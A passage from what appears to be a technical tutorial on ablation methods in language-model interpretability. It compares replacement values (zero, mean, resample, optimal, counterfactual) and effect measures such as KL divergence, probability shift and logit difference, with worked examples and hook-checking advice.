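Li and Janson write $M(x)$ for the model's output on prompt $x$, and $M_A(x, a)$ for its output when component $A$ has the value $a$ instead of its ordinary value $A(x)$. In this notation the common choices are

- zero ablation: $a = 0$
- mean ablation: $a = \mathbb{E}[A(X')]$, the average over a reference set of prompts
- resample ablation: $a = A(x')$, the value on another prompt $x'$ drawn at random
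- optimal ablation: $a = a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X,a),\, M(X))\big]$, the constant that keeps the outputs closest to the original ones, where $\mathcal{L}$ is usually KL divergence.

The choice of replacement matters most for components whose activation is rarely near zero. Suppose a neuron's activation $a$ has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Its contribution to the stream is $10\,w$ plus a small part that varies with the prompt. A later neuron might compute $\max(0, a - 8)$, which is usually around 2. Mean ablation fixes $a$ at 10 and the later neuron at 2, so it removes only the variation. Zero ablation fixes both at 0, so it also removes a constant that carries no information about the prompt but that the later layers need to work as before. The average squared change in activation is 1 for mean ablation, 2 for resampling and 101 for zero ablation.

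*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same division for attention heads but uses zero ablation, as a deliberately aggressive test of what happens when a group of heads is turned off completely. That is a legitimate question, but a label such as "city names" concerns a different one, which is whether the model uses the component's information about the prompt.

The reference set for the mean also matters. On ordinary text a city neuron is inactive at most tokens, so its mean is close to zero and mean ablation is nearly the same as zero ablation. If every prompt in the reference set has a city name at the same position, the mean there is high. Mean ablation then removes the information about which city it was but keeps the signal that there was a city. Resampling has the same limitation. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of running "The Colosseum is in" with activations from "The Louvre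 is in". This locates the parts of the model that respond to the particular landmark, but not the parts that do the same thing for both.

Prompts of different lengths complicate mean ablation. Li and Janson average activations over 20,000 prompts, separately at each position. If only one prompt has, say, a 25th token, the average at that position is that prompt's own activation, and mean ablation removes nothing there. They therefore pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

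### The objection that the activations are unrealistic

Training adjusts the later layers to the activations they receive. An ablation may give them activations they never received in training, which alone may cause errors in the output. Huang names this as a limitation of zeroing heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

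Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm from false information in the replacement, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or can contradict what other components supply. They imagine a classifier with two possible inputs that relies entirely on one component and is always certain of its answer. If the information is deleted, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, at a KL divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If it instead receives the component's value from the other input, it is certain of the wrong label and the KL divergence is infinite. That value occurs regularly in normal operation, so replacing a component's activation with a realistic one can still cause spoofing.

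The mean usually has a plausible size, but some neurons never take their mean value. For example, a neuron that is near 0 half the time and near 20 the other half has a mean of about 10. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) examined the individual numbers that attention heads produce before the output projection in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. Most were centred on zero, but a minority were not, and some had two peaks. They therefore also tried replacing each number with its most common value, which they call peak ablation.

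Resampling replaces a component's value with one it actually takes on another input, but the rest of the network is still processing the original prompt. When Pochinkov and colleagues ablated a random half of these numbers in Mistral 7B, the share of next tokens predicted correctly fell from 60% to 51% with peak ablation, 50% with the mean and 48% with zero. With resampling, it fell to between 18% and 27%. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text. Values from similar prompts would probably reduce accuracy less.

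Many researchers pair each prompt with a counterfactual one that differs in only a few words, such as the names of two people, and replace the component's output with its output on the counterfactual prompt. The replacement is then consistent with most of the original prompt. But because the counterfactual is based on the original, the replacement may carry some of the information that the ablation should remove. Many kinds of text also have no suitable counterfactual. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later token by one position.

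Zero would be a safe replacement value in a model trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also tends to spread each job over many components, which makes single components harder to study. They also doubt that "out of distribution" is a useful standard inside a network. The other neurons in a layer almost determine any one neuron's value, so nearly every edit creates a combination that never occurs naturally. The edit is harmless if later layers respond to the new value as they would to the old one.

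*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, addresses the objection differently. It compares each ablation with other disturbances of the same size at the same place. These disturbances serve the same purpose as random controls in language models.

### The constant that does least harm

Li and Janson start by asking how well the model could have done without the component. If two replacements both contain no information about the prompt and one does more harm, the extra harm cannot come from the lost information. They conclude that the right measure is the smallest harm any such replacement causes.

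The proof that optimal ablation achieves this minimum is short. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss, over all prompts, when the component has the constant value $a$. A random replacement $R$ that is independent of the prompt has the average loss $\mathbb{E}[g(R)]$. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value that goes into it, so

$$\mathbb{E}[g(R)] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*).$$

Suppose replacing a component's output with each of three constants gives losses of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Drawing one of the constants at random for each prompt gives an average loss of 0.43, while always using the third gives 0.1. The best constant therefore gives a loss no higher than mean ablation or zero ablation, which use constants, or resampling, which draws values at random. This may not hold for counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the prompt.

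There is no general formula for $a^*$. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. When the output is a linear function of the component and the loss is a squared distance, the mean is already the best constant. Asiaee gives an approximation for other cases. When the loss measures distance from the original output, this approximation reduces to a mean of the activations, weighted by the curvature of the loss at each prompt. The curvature is how quickly the loss grows as the activation moves away from its ordinary value. For two prompts with activations 2 and 10 and curvatures 3 and 1, the estimate is $(3 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 10)/4 = 4$, while the plain mean is 6.

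Li and Janson tested the methods on all 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. The task was again to name the person who receives something. They created the counterfactual by changing the names in the prompt.

| Replacement | Average KL divergence | Optimal result as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11% | 0.59 |
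| Mean | 0.0405 | 33% | 0.83 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 18% | 0.83 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.91 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 89% | 1 |

For a typical component, then, a better constant would remove about two thirds of the effect under mean ablation and nearly nine tenths of the effect under zero ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of this excess to spoofing, because their definition of spoofing also includes the loss of a constant that later layers rely on.

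Optimal constants also changed the results for whole circuits, meaning subsets of the model's connections that can do a task while everything else is ablated. With 1,000 connections, the best circuit on the names task had a KL divergence 62% lower with optimal constants than with means, and 32% lower than with counterfactual values. Another experiment, on GPT-2 XL, replaced the subject of a factual prompt with either random noise or an optimal constant and tested which layers could restore the answer. The best group of five attention layers recovered 20% of the lost probability with noise and 43% with an optimal constant. Recovery from a range of middle layers that had seemed slightly useful with noise fell from 7% to about 2% with the constant.

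### What the choice of constant leaves open

A small effect under optimal ablation shows that the model can do without the component if it receives a helpful constant, but the intact model may still use the component. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal constants may bring out mechanisms that the model did not use for the task before, although they think it unlikely that models have many of these. Some spoofing can also remain, because a component that always gives exact information may have no value that means "unknown". The best constant also depends on the prompts and the loss. Fitting it on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another guards against a constant that only suits the first set.

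The benchmark *MIB* (2025) later found little advantage for optimal constants in circuit discovery. It used several replacements with the same search method and scored how far the resulting circuits departed from the full model, with 0 as a perfect score. For the names task on GPT-2 small, mean ablation scored 0.29, optimal ablation 0.30 and counterfactual ablation 0.03, against 0.75 for random circuits. The scoring used counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found the same way. On a small model trained to contain a known circuit, where this bias doesn't arise, the search did slightly better with means and optimal constants than with counterfactuals. Optimal ablation also became too slow on larger models. *MIB* scores circuits, not the effects of single components, so its results don't contradict the loss gaps in the table. But they give little reason to do the extra computation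 for optimal constants in a circuit search.

The difference between zero and mean ablation depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated units related to grammar in seven language models. In five of them, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher, and average activations were close to zero. The correlation was 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2, where averages are often far from zero. García-Carrasco and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small fit this pattern. On a task about acronyms, they could remove about 20% of the model with zero ablation before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed a third of the model, including all but two attention heads, and it still answered every validation prompt correctly.

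On Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing the same five heads with zeros lowered results on mathematical word problems by 40.6%, and replacing them with means lowered results by 36.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Even in GPT-2 small, different methods can identify the same component as most important. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP block ranked highest for recalling facts whether components were replaced with zeros, means or values from other prompts.

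A sensible procedure is to check whether the component's average output is far from zero and, if it is, to repeat the knockout with the mean. A result that appears only under zero ablation may be due to removing that average. The random components need the same replacement method as the target, because zeroing the target while giving the random components their best constants would make almost any target look important. Removing random components can also have a large effect. In the study of grammar units, mean ablation lowered accuracy by 7.9% when applied to the selected units and by 5.8% when applied to random ones.

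### Checking the code before the result

The random control does not reveal a misplaced hook. If the code zeroes slices of the attention output that mix several heads, it makes the same mistake for the target and the random heads, and one slice can still matter more than the others. Huang's software therefore runs several tests on a small model before any experiment.

One test is to record the input of the output projection with and without the hook. With the hook, the chosen head's values must all be zero, and all other values must be unchanged. The faulty hook fails this test because it leaves the projection's input unchanged, even though it alters the model's logits. A changed output is therefore no evidence that the right component is missing. For a neuron or latent, the equivalent test is to subtract the old activation from the new one and confirm that the difference is exactly the intended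 edit, only at the intended positions. Activations in later layers will also change, so the comparison has to take place at the point of the cut.

Another test is to remove the hook, run the same prompt again and check that the output exactly matches the original. A hook left active by mistake would distort the next baseline and every later comparison. After an edit to the weights, the same test shows whether the researcher has fully restored them. It also helps to have the hook overwrite a component with its own recorded value. If this changes the output, the hook is doing something besides replacing the component.

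## How to measure the effect: KL divergence, probability shift and their limits

Once the code passes these checks, every prompt yields two next-token distributions, one from the intact model and one from the ablated model. In Llama-3.1-8B, each distribution contains about 128,000 probabilities. Researchers have to reduce the difference between the two distributions to one or two numbers, and two reasonable measures can rank the same ablations in opposite orders.

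### The usual measures

Write $p$ for the original distribution and $q$ for the ablated one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original to the ablated distribution is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The logarithm is the amount by which token $i$'s log-probability fell. The sum is the average of these falls over the vocabulary, weighted by the original probabilities. KL divergence is never negative and is measured in nats. In the "an" experiment of Shilov and colleagues, the median KL divergence was 4.99. On a prompt with that value, token probabilities fell by a factor of $e^{4.99} \approx 147$, as a geometric average weighted by the intact model's probabilities.

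Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the KL divergence usually changes its value, so researchers have to state the order. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both orders and cannot exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) use it in *IHDec* to measure how much each part of a prompt influences the output.

Other measures follow a chosen token $a$, usually the correct answer:

- The probability shift is $q_a - p_a$.
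- The log-probability change is $\ln q_a - \ln p_a$.
- The logit difference is $z_a - z_b$, where $b$ is a rival token. The effect of an ablation is the change in this difference.
- Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the correct answer first, either in the whole vocabulary or among a few candidates.

Softmax divides all probabilities by the same sum, so the logit difference equals $\ln(p_a/p_b)$ and does not depend on any third token.

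Some tasks need variants of these measures. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses ten phrases for degrees of confidence, such as "Highly likely". Its logit difference is the logit of the phrase the model originally chose minus the average logit of the other nine. It also counts how often an intervention changes the top token, a measure that requires no correct answer. Other tasks have many correct answers. If a sentence says that something began in 1732 and breaks off after a second "17", any number above 32 can follow. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, scores such prompts as the total probability of all later years minus that of all other years.

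### Three ablations of one prediction

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens and the intact model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with the correct answer first. One ablation changes the distribution to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Its KL divergence is

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.243 - 0.153 + 0 = 0.090.$$

The table compares it with two other ablations of the same prediction and gives the logit difference between the answer and the second token.

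| Ablated distribution | KL divergence | Probability shift | Log-probability change | Change in logit difference | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.090 | −0.2 | −0.41 | −0.92 | now wrong |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.220 | 0 | 0 | +1.10 | still correct |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.157 | +0.2 | +0.29 | +1.39 | still correct |

Only the ablation to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) lowers the correct answer's probability, yet it has the smallest KL divergence. The ablation with the largest KL divergence leaves the answer's probability unchanged and moves probability between the two wrong tokens. KL divergence is positive whenever the distribution changes, but it doesn't show which tokens gained or lost probability, or whether the change helps.

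The logit difference also has a weakness, because it depends on the choice of rival token. For (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) it rises by 1.10 against the second token, falls by 1.10 against the third, and does not change against the average of the two. A researcher who picks the rival after seeing the results can therefore report an increase, a decrease or no change.

A small KL divergence limits how much any token's probability can have changed. By Pinsker's inequality, the change is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, so a KL divergence of 0.001 rules out any shift above about 0.022. For the harmful ablation the limit is 0.212, barely above the actual shift of 0.2. A small shift in the answer's probability does not guarantee a small KL divergence, since (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) has a sizeable KL divergence and no shift in the answer.

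### Averaging over a whole text

Many behaviours extend over more than one token. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, had the intact model write a response to each prompt. They then gave the ablated model the same response to read and compared the two next-token distributions at each of its $T$ positions:

$$\bar D = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \parallel q_t).$$

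If the ablated model had written its own response, every comparison after the first differing word would have mixed the effect of the ablation with the effect of different preceding text.

They chose this measure because it works for open-ended prompts, which have no clearly correct answer. They also call it a proxy for the model's performance, but the worked example shows why that is risky. They tested performance separately by adding noise to the same kinds of components and scoring the model on mathematics problems.

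An average over positions can also hide a concentrated effect, for example when a neuron matters only after city names. A KL divergence of 2 at one position in a hundred and zero elsewhere averages 0.02, the same as a divergence of 0.02 at every position. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) averages only over positions relevant to the output being studied, which avoids this problem but makes the result depend on the choice of positions.

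### Why KL divergence grows with the square of a small change

Suppose an ablation changes the logits from $z$ to $z + \delta$. Let $A(z) = \ln \sum_i e^{z_i}$, so that $\ln p_i = z_i - A(z)$. Inserting this into the definition of KL divergence gives, as *JuDi* (2026) shows,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = A(z + \delta) - A(z) - p^\top \delta.$$

The gradient of $A$ is $p$, and its matrix of second derivatives is $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, the Fisher matrix of the softmax function. For small $\delta$, therefore, $A(z+\delta) \approx A(z) + p^\top\delta + \tfrac12 \delta^\top F \delta$. The terms $A(z)$ and $p^\top\delta$ cancel, which leaves

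$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top F\, \delta = \tfrac12 \Big[ \sum_i p_i \delta_i^2 - \Big( \sum_i p_i \delta_i \Big)^2 \Big].$$

The bracketed term is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. Adding the same number to every logit gives zero variance and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A small change to the logit of a very unlikely token adds almost nothing to the variance.

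The formula can be checked on the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) by raising only the second token's logit.

| Rise in logit | Exact KL divergence | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00106 | 0.00105 |
| 0.2 | 0.00431 | 0.00420 |
| 2 | 0.470 | 0.420 |
| 4 | 1.638 | 1.680 |

Doubling the change from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the KL divergence by about 4. When the change doubles from 2 to 4, the factor is 3.5, and from 4 to 8 it is 2.7. The factor falls because KL divergence gradually becomes proportional to the change as the change grows.

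If removing the target component gives a KL divergence of 0.04 and removing random components gives 0.01, the divergence is four times as large for the target, but the logit changes may be only twice as large. When both effects are small, the ratio of the square roots of the KL divergences is closer to the ratio of the logit changes.

The same law applies to edits inside the model. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) considers adding $\alpha v$ to an activation, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ a small number. If the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation, then

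$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top J^\top F J\, v.$$

KL divergence therefore starts out flat as an edit grows, whatever the model, which can mislead when flatness is what is being studied. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, studied plateaus, regions in which pushing activations away from their normal values has little effect on the model. They pushed activations in an early layer of GPT-2 small in a hundred small steps and measured the straight-line distance between final-layer activations, because plots of KL divergence tended to obscure the plateaus. The square law is a likely reason, since it produces a flat start even where there is no plateau.

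### Why a gradient estimate of KL divergence is always zero

Attribution patching, which estimates an edit's effect by multiplying the edit by the gradient, fails completely for KL divergence. Before the edit, the KL divergence is zero, which is its minimum, and *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that the gradient at a minimum is zero. The estimate is therefore zero for every component, even one the model cannot do without. Guo and colleagues did not have this problem because they took the gradient of the answer's log-probability.

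*SAGE* (2024) describes one solution, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the component's ordinary value and its replacement. In the case above, where the second token's logit rises by 2 and the true KL divergence is 0.47, the gradient at the starting point predicts 0. Using only the end point gives 0.92, four evenly spaced points give 0.58 and ten give 0.52. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* uses seven steps with a KL measure. One of its results, a gap in how similar certain attributions are, was 0.06 with one step, 0.10 with two or three, and between 0.26 and 0.31 with four or more. One step would not have been enough to detect the gap, because the confidence interval included zero.

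Another solution is to use the quadratic formula. *Jacobian Scopes* shows that $J^\top F J$ is exactly the matrix of second derivatives at the starting point, so we can compute it without second derivatives of the network. The result still describes only small edits.

Gradient estimates can be poor even when the gradient is not zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with the effects of real interventions on connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in those effects and were on average about twice as large. For a short list of target components, running the actual ablation takes little enough compute that such estimates are unnecessary.

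### A probability shift depends on the starting point

When a token's logit changes slightly and all others stay the same, its probability changes by $p(1-p)$ times as much. That factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Equal probability shifts can therefore come from very different changes in logits. The table below lists the logit change that would produce each fall in probability if only the answer's logit changed.

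| Fall in probability | Probability shift | Log-probability change | Logit change | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −2.40 | 0.071 |
| 0.50 to 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.20 | −0.36 | 0.016 |

The fall from 0.99 is almost seven times as large as the fall from 0.50 when measured in logits, but only half as large when measured in log-probability. Log-probability can hardly rise once the answer is nearly certain, and for the same reason it falls little until the answer is much less certain.

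Heimersheim and Nanda give the same warning about increases. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the logit difference because components add vectors to the residual stream, and these vectors contribute almost directly to the logits. A head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name changes the logit difference by 1 however confident the model is, but its effect on the probability depends on what the other components have contributed.

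Comparing a target with random components on the same prompts removes part of the problem, because both knockouts start from the same probabilities. It does not help with comparisons between behaviours, where a neuron may seem to matter more for rivers than for cities only because the model was less certain about the rivers.

The logit difference can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda note that damage that makes the model's output more uniform brings the logits of all candidates closer together. If the intact model strongly preferred the correct answer, the logit difference will then fall even if the removed component had nothing to do with the choice. They recommend looking at the individual answers as well. To predict what a chatbot will write, the relevant measure is the probability, since the software samples from it.

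### What averages and accuracy conceal

Suppose an ablation lowers the answer's probability by 0.3 on half the prompts and raises it by 0.3 on the other half. The average shift is zero, the same as for a component with no effect. The average absolute shift is 0.3, the same as for a component whose removal lowers the probability by 0.3 on every prompt. Absolute shifts also can't cancel out, so small disturbances in both directions give even irrelevant components an average above zero.

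Such mixtures of positive and negative shifts are common. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, ablated single SAE latents in Gemma models and recorded the probability of the token that the intact model had ranked first. The ablation raised that probability in 46% of the measurements. A latent's alignment with the output layer had a correlation of 0.23 with the size of the shift, but only 0.02 with the signed shift. Judging importance by the signed shift would therefore have made alignment look irrelevant.

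Accuracy discards even more, because it changes only when the order of the top candidates changes. In *From Correlation to Cause*, removing all ten name latents reduced GPT-2's margin for the correct name by about a tenth, but the model still nearly always chose the right one. Accuracy can also overstate a component's effect near a threshold. If several components each contribute a little, the one whose removal happens to reverse the order may look decisive, although it contributed no more than the others.

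Near-perfect accuracy on one task is poor evidence that a model has not changed. In a comparison of whole models, Elimadi trained seven versions of GPT-2 small, six of them with training that makes a model harder to mislead with small changes to its input. On the task of naming the person who receives something, all seven had accuracy between 99.4% and 99.6%. On the task with years, the probability score ranged from 0.671 in the ordinary version to 0.442 in the most resistant one. Because the tasks also differ, the comparison doesn't prove that accuracy on the names task hid a similar decline.

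Accuracy also has a floor. If a model already chooses at random between two names, no ablation can reduce its accuracy by much. Before measuring, a researcher should check that the intact model's accuracy is neither near-perfect nor near chance, or else use a continuous measure.

### When the measure changes which components look important

These differences have affected published maps of where models do their work. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared measures on older models. Their experiments ran in the opposite direction from an ablation. They altered a prompt so that the model lost the right answer, restored the original activation of one component or a few adjacent ones, and measured how far the answer recovered. For the logit difference $\mathrm{LD}$ they used

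$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{restored}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{altered}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{altered}}},$$

which is 0 for no recovery and 1 for full recovery.

One study altered factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" by swapping in a different landmark, then restored the original MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL five layers at a time. An earlier, influential study had concluded that the model retrieves the fact at the last token of the subject. The total effect at that token was 4.33 times the effect at the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With random noise instead of a landmark swap, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the two measures ranked the tokens in opposite order.

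Probability also missed a component that works against the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that lower the model's preference for the correct name, 10.7 in layer 10 and 11.10 in layer 11. Restoring such a head should make the answer less likely. But on the altered prompts the answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so it could fall by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which meant a fall of at least 0.027. Restoring head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, so this measure missed it, while the logit difference and KL divergence both detected it. When a stronger alteration reduced the answer's probability to 0.0005, probability missed both heads, but the logit difference still detected them.

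Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference and advise against probability. They also consider KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits. Probability cannot fall below zero, but this is less of a problem in an ablation, which starts from the intact model, where the answer usually has a high probability. The upper limit of one is then more of a problem, because removing a head that opposes the answer can hardly raise a probability of 0.99.

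Whether their argument for the logit difference holds depends on the question. They imagine a head that raises the logits of all names equally. This head doesn't affect the choice between "John" and "Mary", so it rightly has no effect on the logit difference between them. But if the label being tested is "promotes names", the head fits the label and the logit difference fails to show it. For the same reason, to test whether a neuron promotes country names after a city, the country name should be compared with a word that is not a country.

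Different measures sometimes give nearly the same result. *Weight Patching* (2026) looked for the heads and neurons that Llama-3.1-8B needs for a task about capital cities. KL divergence and the similarity of an internal vector to a reference gave nearly identical maps of these components. Agreement of this kind makes a result more convincing, though the comparison covered only one task and did not include probability or the logit difference.

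### Where in the text to measure an SAE latent

A latent is active at many tokens, and removing it can have a different effect at each. In the text that Noël used, latents of publicly released SAEs were active at a median of 103 positions. Researchers conventionally measure the effect at the token where the latent is most active. The choice of token therefore depends on the SAE as well as the language model. Four of the five papers Noël surveyed do not state where they measured the effect.

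Noël matched latents that point in similar directions across six released SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The matched latents activated most strongly on the same token in only 30% to 48% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. Even among nearly identical latents, the share was at most about 60%.

A controlled experiment then separated the effect of the position from the effect of the SAE. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, so that latent 500, for example, began as the same direction in each, and varied one training choice at a time. When Noël measured each SAE at its own preferred positions, disagreement between SAEs about particular latents accounted for 7.6% of the variance in measured effects on Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% on Gemma-3-1B. Measuring all six at the same tokens reduced this to 0.0% and 2.4%. A different rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 0.0% and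 6.3%, so it is uncertain how much disagreement remains on Gemma-3-1B.

Position had an even larger effect within a single SAE. In an earlier analysis on Gemma-2-2B, differences between positions of the same latent accounted for 67.4% of the variance, and differences between latents for 16.9%. Noël could not predict which positions would show large effects. Sequence position and activation strength together explained only 0.5% of the variation. An effect measured at one token may therefore be a poor guide to the latent's effect in general, and researchers should report how many positions they used and how they chose them.

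Removing a latent can also affect predictions at later tokens. Noël divided the KL divergence three tokens after the removal by the KL divergence at the token of the removal. The ratio was 0.38 for latents in layer 5, 0.36 in layer 12, 0.08 in layer 19 and 0.02 in layer 24. After a late layer, few attention heads remain to carry information forward to later tokens. For latents in early layers, measuring only at the token of the removal misses part of the effect.

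### Size of the edit and alignment with the output layer

Strongly active latents contribute longer vectors, and removing a longer vector tends to change the output more. In Noël's data, the median length of the removed vector was 3.6 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.8 for the most frequent tenth. Noël compared the rarest latents of a trained SAE with equally rare latents of an untrained one. The trained latents had about 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones when measured by KL divergence, but 1.69 times the effect after dividing by the length of the removed vector. Neither confidence interval included 1, so the same data supported opposite conclusions depending on the measure.

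Dividing the KL divergence by the length of the edit only partly corrects for size. For small edits, the divergence grows with the square of the length, so doubling the length quadruples the divergence and still doubles the divided value. Dividing by the squared length would correct for this, but only for small edits.

KL divergence also depends on how directly a latent acts on the output. If a latent's direction aligns well with the final matrix, which produces the logits, adding the direction changes the logits even if no later layer responds to it. Noël measured this alignment by $\sqrt{d^\top C d}$, the spread of the latent's direct contributions to the logits, where $d$ is the latent's direction and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. This spread correlated with every measure of the ablation's effect, but more strongly with some than with others.

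| Measure of the effect | Rank correlation with alignment |
|---|---|
| KL divergence divided by length of edit | 0.33 |
| KL divergence | 0.30 |
| Absolute shift of the top token's probability | 0.23 |
| Whether the top token changed | 0.10 |

Noël suggests that KL divergence is the most sensitive measure because it has no upper limit, while the top token can only change once. The difference could also arise because the top token changed in at most 11% of cases, and correlations with such rare events tend to be low. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

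Noël calls alignment a sensitivity rather than a confound, and recommends giving the result both with and without a correction for it. In a sample of a few hundred latents, most of the highly aligned ones correspond to actual words, so the correction would remove effects that the label correctly predicts. The latent with the largest effect in the study, twelve times that of the next, simply raised the logit of the letter "k", but such trivial latents are extremely rare. The direct route may not be the whole explanation. If it were, the correlation should be strongest in the last layers, where few blocks remain to alter the signal, but it was 0.35 in layers 5 and 12 and only 0.09 in layers 19 and 24.

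### Moving a probe's output is not moving the model's behaviour

These measures all describe the language model's own output, but some ablation experiments measure something else. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a monitor for AI agents, which are language models that can call external tools such as a search engine or a database. Before each step, an SAE converts the model's activations into latents, and a linear probe uses these latents to estimate the probability that the step requires a tool. On GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was correct about 75% of the time.

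They then set the ten highest-ranked latents to zero and ran the probe again. Its decision flipped on 4 of 10 test steps, and the average absolute change in its estimated probability was 0.431. Removing random latents had a negligible effect. On Gemma 3 27B, removing 200 latents flipped only 1 of 10 decisions and changed the probability by 0.146.

The knockout test on GPT-OSS-20B showed a large effect and included a random control, but it passed the edited latents only to the probe. The language model never received them, so its next-token distribution did not change and the KL divergence would have been zero. The result shows which latents the monitor relies on, as Tatsat and Shater say. They leave it to future experiments, which would intervene while the model generates text, to test whether these latents control its tool calls.

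For a linear probe, such a result also follows partly from how the probe is calculated. The probe is a weighted sum, so removing a latent changes the sum by the latent's weight times its activation. Latents with large weights and strong activations must therefore have a large effect on the probe, whatever they do in the model. In Tiwari and colleagues' study of the truth probe, the latents with the largest effect on the probe were not the ones that changed the most answers.

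### Which measures to report

The choice follows from the question.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the ablation change the prediction at all? | KL divergence |
| Does it make a given answer more or less likely? | Signed probability shift, with the original probability |
| Does the component favour one answer over another? | Change in logit difference |
| Does the model still answer correctly? | Accuracy |
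| Does a monitor rely on the component? | Change in the monitor's output |

KL divergence is practical for knockouts with random controls because it needs no correct answer, works on any text, and lets researchers match the overall strength of target and control ablations. But a component's label usually implies a more specific effect than KL divergence measures. If a neuron supposedly helps the model name a city's country, removing it should make "France" less likely after "Paris is the capital of". A KL divergence far above that of random components would be equally compatible with "France" becoming more likely, or with a change among words unrelated to countries.

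A signed measure alone can't distinguish a neuron that does nothing from one whose removal rearranges only the rest of the distribution, because both leave the probability of "France" unchanged. Reporting the KL divergence as well separates these cases. If it is also close to zero, the model's prediction on these prompts hardly changed. If it is large, the neuron affects something other than the answer, and the next step is to list the tokens whose probabilities changed most.

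Some studies already use both kinds of measure. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) examines a small set of added weights that improved the reasoning of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. It uses KL divergence to compare the effects of removing each of the 448 parts of this set, and scores on reasoning tests to measure the effect of removing all the parts in attention blocks or all those in MLP blocks. Without the attention parts, the model still did better than the original model. Without the MLP parts, it did badly on all three tests and worse than the original on one. The KL divergences also suggested that the MLP parts mattered more, but they could not have shown that the attention parts alone would do harm.

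Elimadi measured both how ablating SAE latents changed the full output distribution and how much the latents were estimated to contribute to the task. The study compared two models, with three SAEs trained for each. The task measure ranked the models in the same order with all three SAEs, but the KL ranking reversed with one of them. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that running the model takes most of the compute. Once both distributions are available, computing another measure takes almost no more, so there is little reason to save only one.

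## How to choose random components of equal size

Researchers compare a knockout's effect with the effect of removing random components of equal size, but "equal size" can mean an equal number of components, equally strong activations, equally large output weights or an equally large disturbance of the model. Each kind of matching rules out a different explanation for a large effect. Choosing the random neurons from the target's layer, rather than from the whole model, also rules out the layer as the reason the target matters more.

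### Number, type and layer

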